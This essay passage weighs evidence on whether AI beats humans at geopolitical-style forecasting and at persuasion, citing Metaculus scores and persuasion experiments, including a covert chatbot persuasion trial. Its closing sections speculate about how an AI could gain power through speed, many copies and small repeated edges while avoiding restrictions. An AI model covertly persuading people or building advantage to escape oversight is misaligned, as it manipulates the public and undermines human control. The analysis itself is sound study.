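Narayanan and Kapoor made their claim testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

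Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that the two teams had 99 questions in common that spring. A typical question for the bots was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each season. A score of zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better.

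| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap was so small that, if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce one at least as large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

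Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them.

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes was leading on 20 August 2026 with 661 points, ahead of two humans with 621 and 588. AI systems took the top two places when the cup ended in September, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). No AI had won it before. But first place in a large field depends partly on luck, so the comparison between teams is better evidence.

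The bots have therefore roughly matched human forecasters on short-term questions, and they did it without an exact simulator of world politics. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the questions are short-term and that AI systems lean on prediction-market prices. It describes a case in which the market moved but superforecasters barely changed their forecast about the US Federal Reserve, because the Fed itself had given no signal. The superforecasters turned out to be right, while an AI that follows the market would have changed its forecast.

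Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about prices is important. A bot that copies a market relies on the judgement of the people who trade there, so it could match them without being able to do much better.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie if humans were already near the limit, but the bots could also be tied with humans because they are about to overtake them. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, then about one point by the summer. If they stay level with the professionals for several more seasons while the underlying models keep improving at other things, the case for a ceiling will be much stronger. A clear lead for the bots would show that the human teams had not reached the limit, but even a clear lead would be little evidence of dominance if it were small.

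Forecasters' scores don't directly measure how close they are to the best possible performance. Scott Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that even a perfect record means little if the questions are easy, so the only way to judge forecasters is to compare them with each other. But two forecasters who perform equally well may both be near the limit or both be far below it.

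These questions also cover only the next few months. On Barak and Edelman's account, AI's advantage should be largest over such short periods, so a tie here is evidence against a large advantage over a decade. The evidence is mild because both teams mostly work from the same public information, and a strategist with better sources might do better than either.

### Persuasion

AI has surpassed humans at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could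 win bonuses of up to £1,000.

The debaters shifted people's views 8.3 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did, and the AI systems shifted them a further 4.6 points. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. Most of the debaters then returned to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

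Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI systems with professional fundraisers. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

This doesn't strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. They had already discounted an earlier test in which people could give up £20, since people often donate to charity willingly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites people who harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Those cases include no comparison with human manipulators, so they can't show that AI is better at manipulation.

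The results are evidence against the idea behind the prediction, because the best human persuaders were evidently not near the limit of persuasiveness in text conversations. They are also evidence against the claim that speed rarely matters. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and reply length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and the accuracy of those claims hardly mattered.

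Being more persuasive than humans in a fourteen-minute chat is still far from dominance. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' remaining effect was 1.5 points smaller than the AI's and too small to detect.

Suppose a campaign got one voter in ten to have such a conversation and, generously, that each point of opinion became a point of votes. An advantage of 5 points per conversation would move the total vote by half a point, or by 0.15 points if only the 1.5-point difference remained by election day. Even 0.15 points could decide a very close election, unless the other side was using the same model.

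Getting people to listen is a further obstacle. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. Some were given a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. The researchers arranged a single openly persuasive conversation for another group, which moved opinion by 21 points, but people outside an experiment can decline to have that conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI's success in studies has carried over to real politics. Some covert campaigns may have gone unnoticed, but a very powerful one should have left some trace.

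### Speed, copies and coordination

Hackenburg's results suggest that an AI could gain an advantage without having better ideas than people. When slowed down, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-coached debater, but at full speed it could fit about three times as many factual claims into a conversation. The same may be true of strategy, since an AI that only just matched human strategists could work faster than a human staff and run as thousands of copies.

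In one of the experiments, a typical canvasser from the fundraising firm had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. Ten thousand copies of a model could hold as many in ten minutes, if that many people were willing to talk.

Copies also let an AI take part in enough contests for luck to average out, which is when unpredictability protects people least. On a European roulette wheel, for example, the casino wins an even-money bet only 51.4% of the time, but over 10,000 equal bets it has a better than 99% chance of coming out ahead. It also limits the size of each bet so that no single spin can ruin it. An AI with a slight advantage in trading, negotiation or hiring could grow rich in much the same way, without attempting a brilliant ten-year plan.

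This route has its own limits. The copies' shared blind spots have the same effect as shared luck in a war. Adding different systems doesn't automatically help either. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer contest, the larger team did about 12 points worse than the professionals, because so many of its members were poor forecasters. Speed is also of little use while a planner waits for an enemy to reply or a factory to open. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to handle the few jobs that need superhuman speed by building narrow tools and keeping overall control themselves, as people do with nuclear reactors. But their analysis leaves out military AI, and a slow human decision could do the most harm in war.

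The other players can also change the rules. Casinos throw out card counters, who have only a small advantage, because they can see one person winning steadily. Governments might similarly respond to an AI that kept winning by breaking up its owner or restricting what it could buy. This would be harder if the gains were spread across hundreds of firms renting the same model, because each firm would seem to be succeeding independently.
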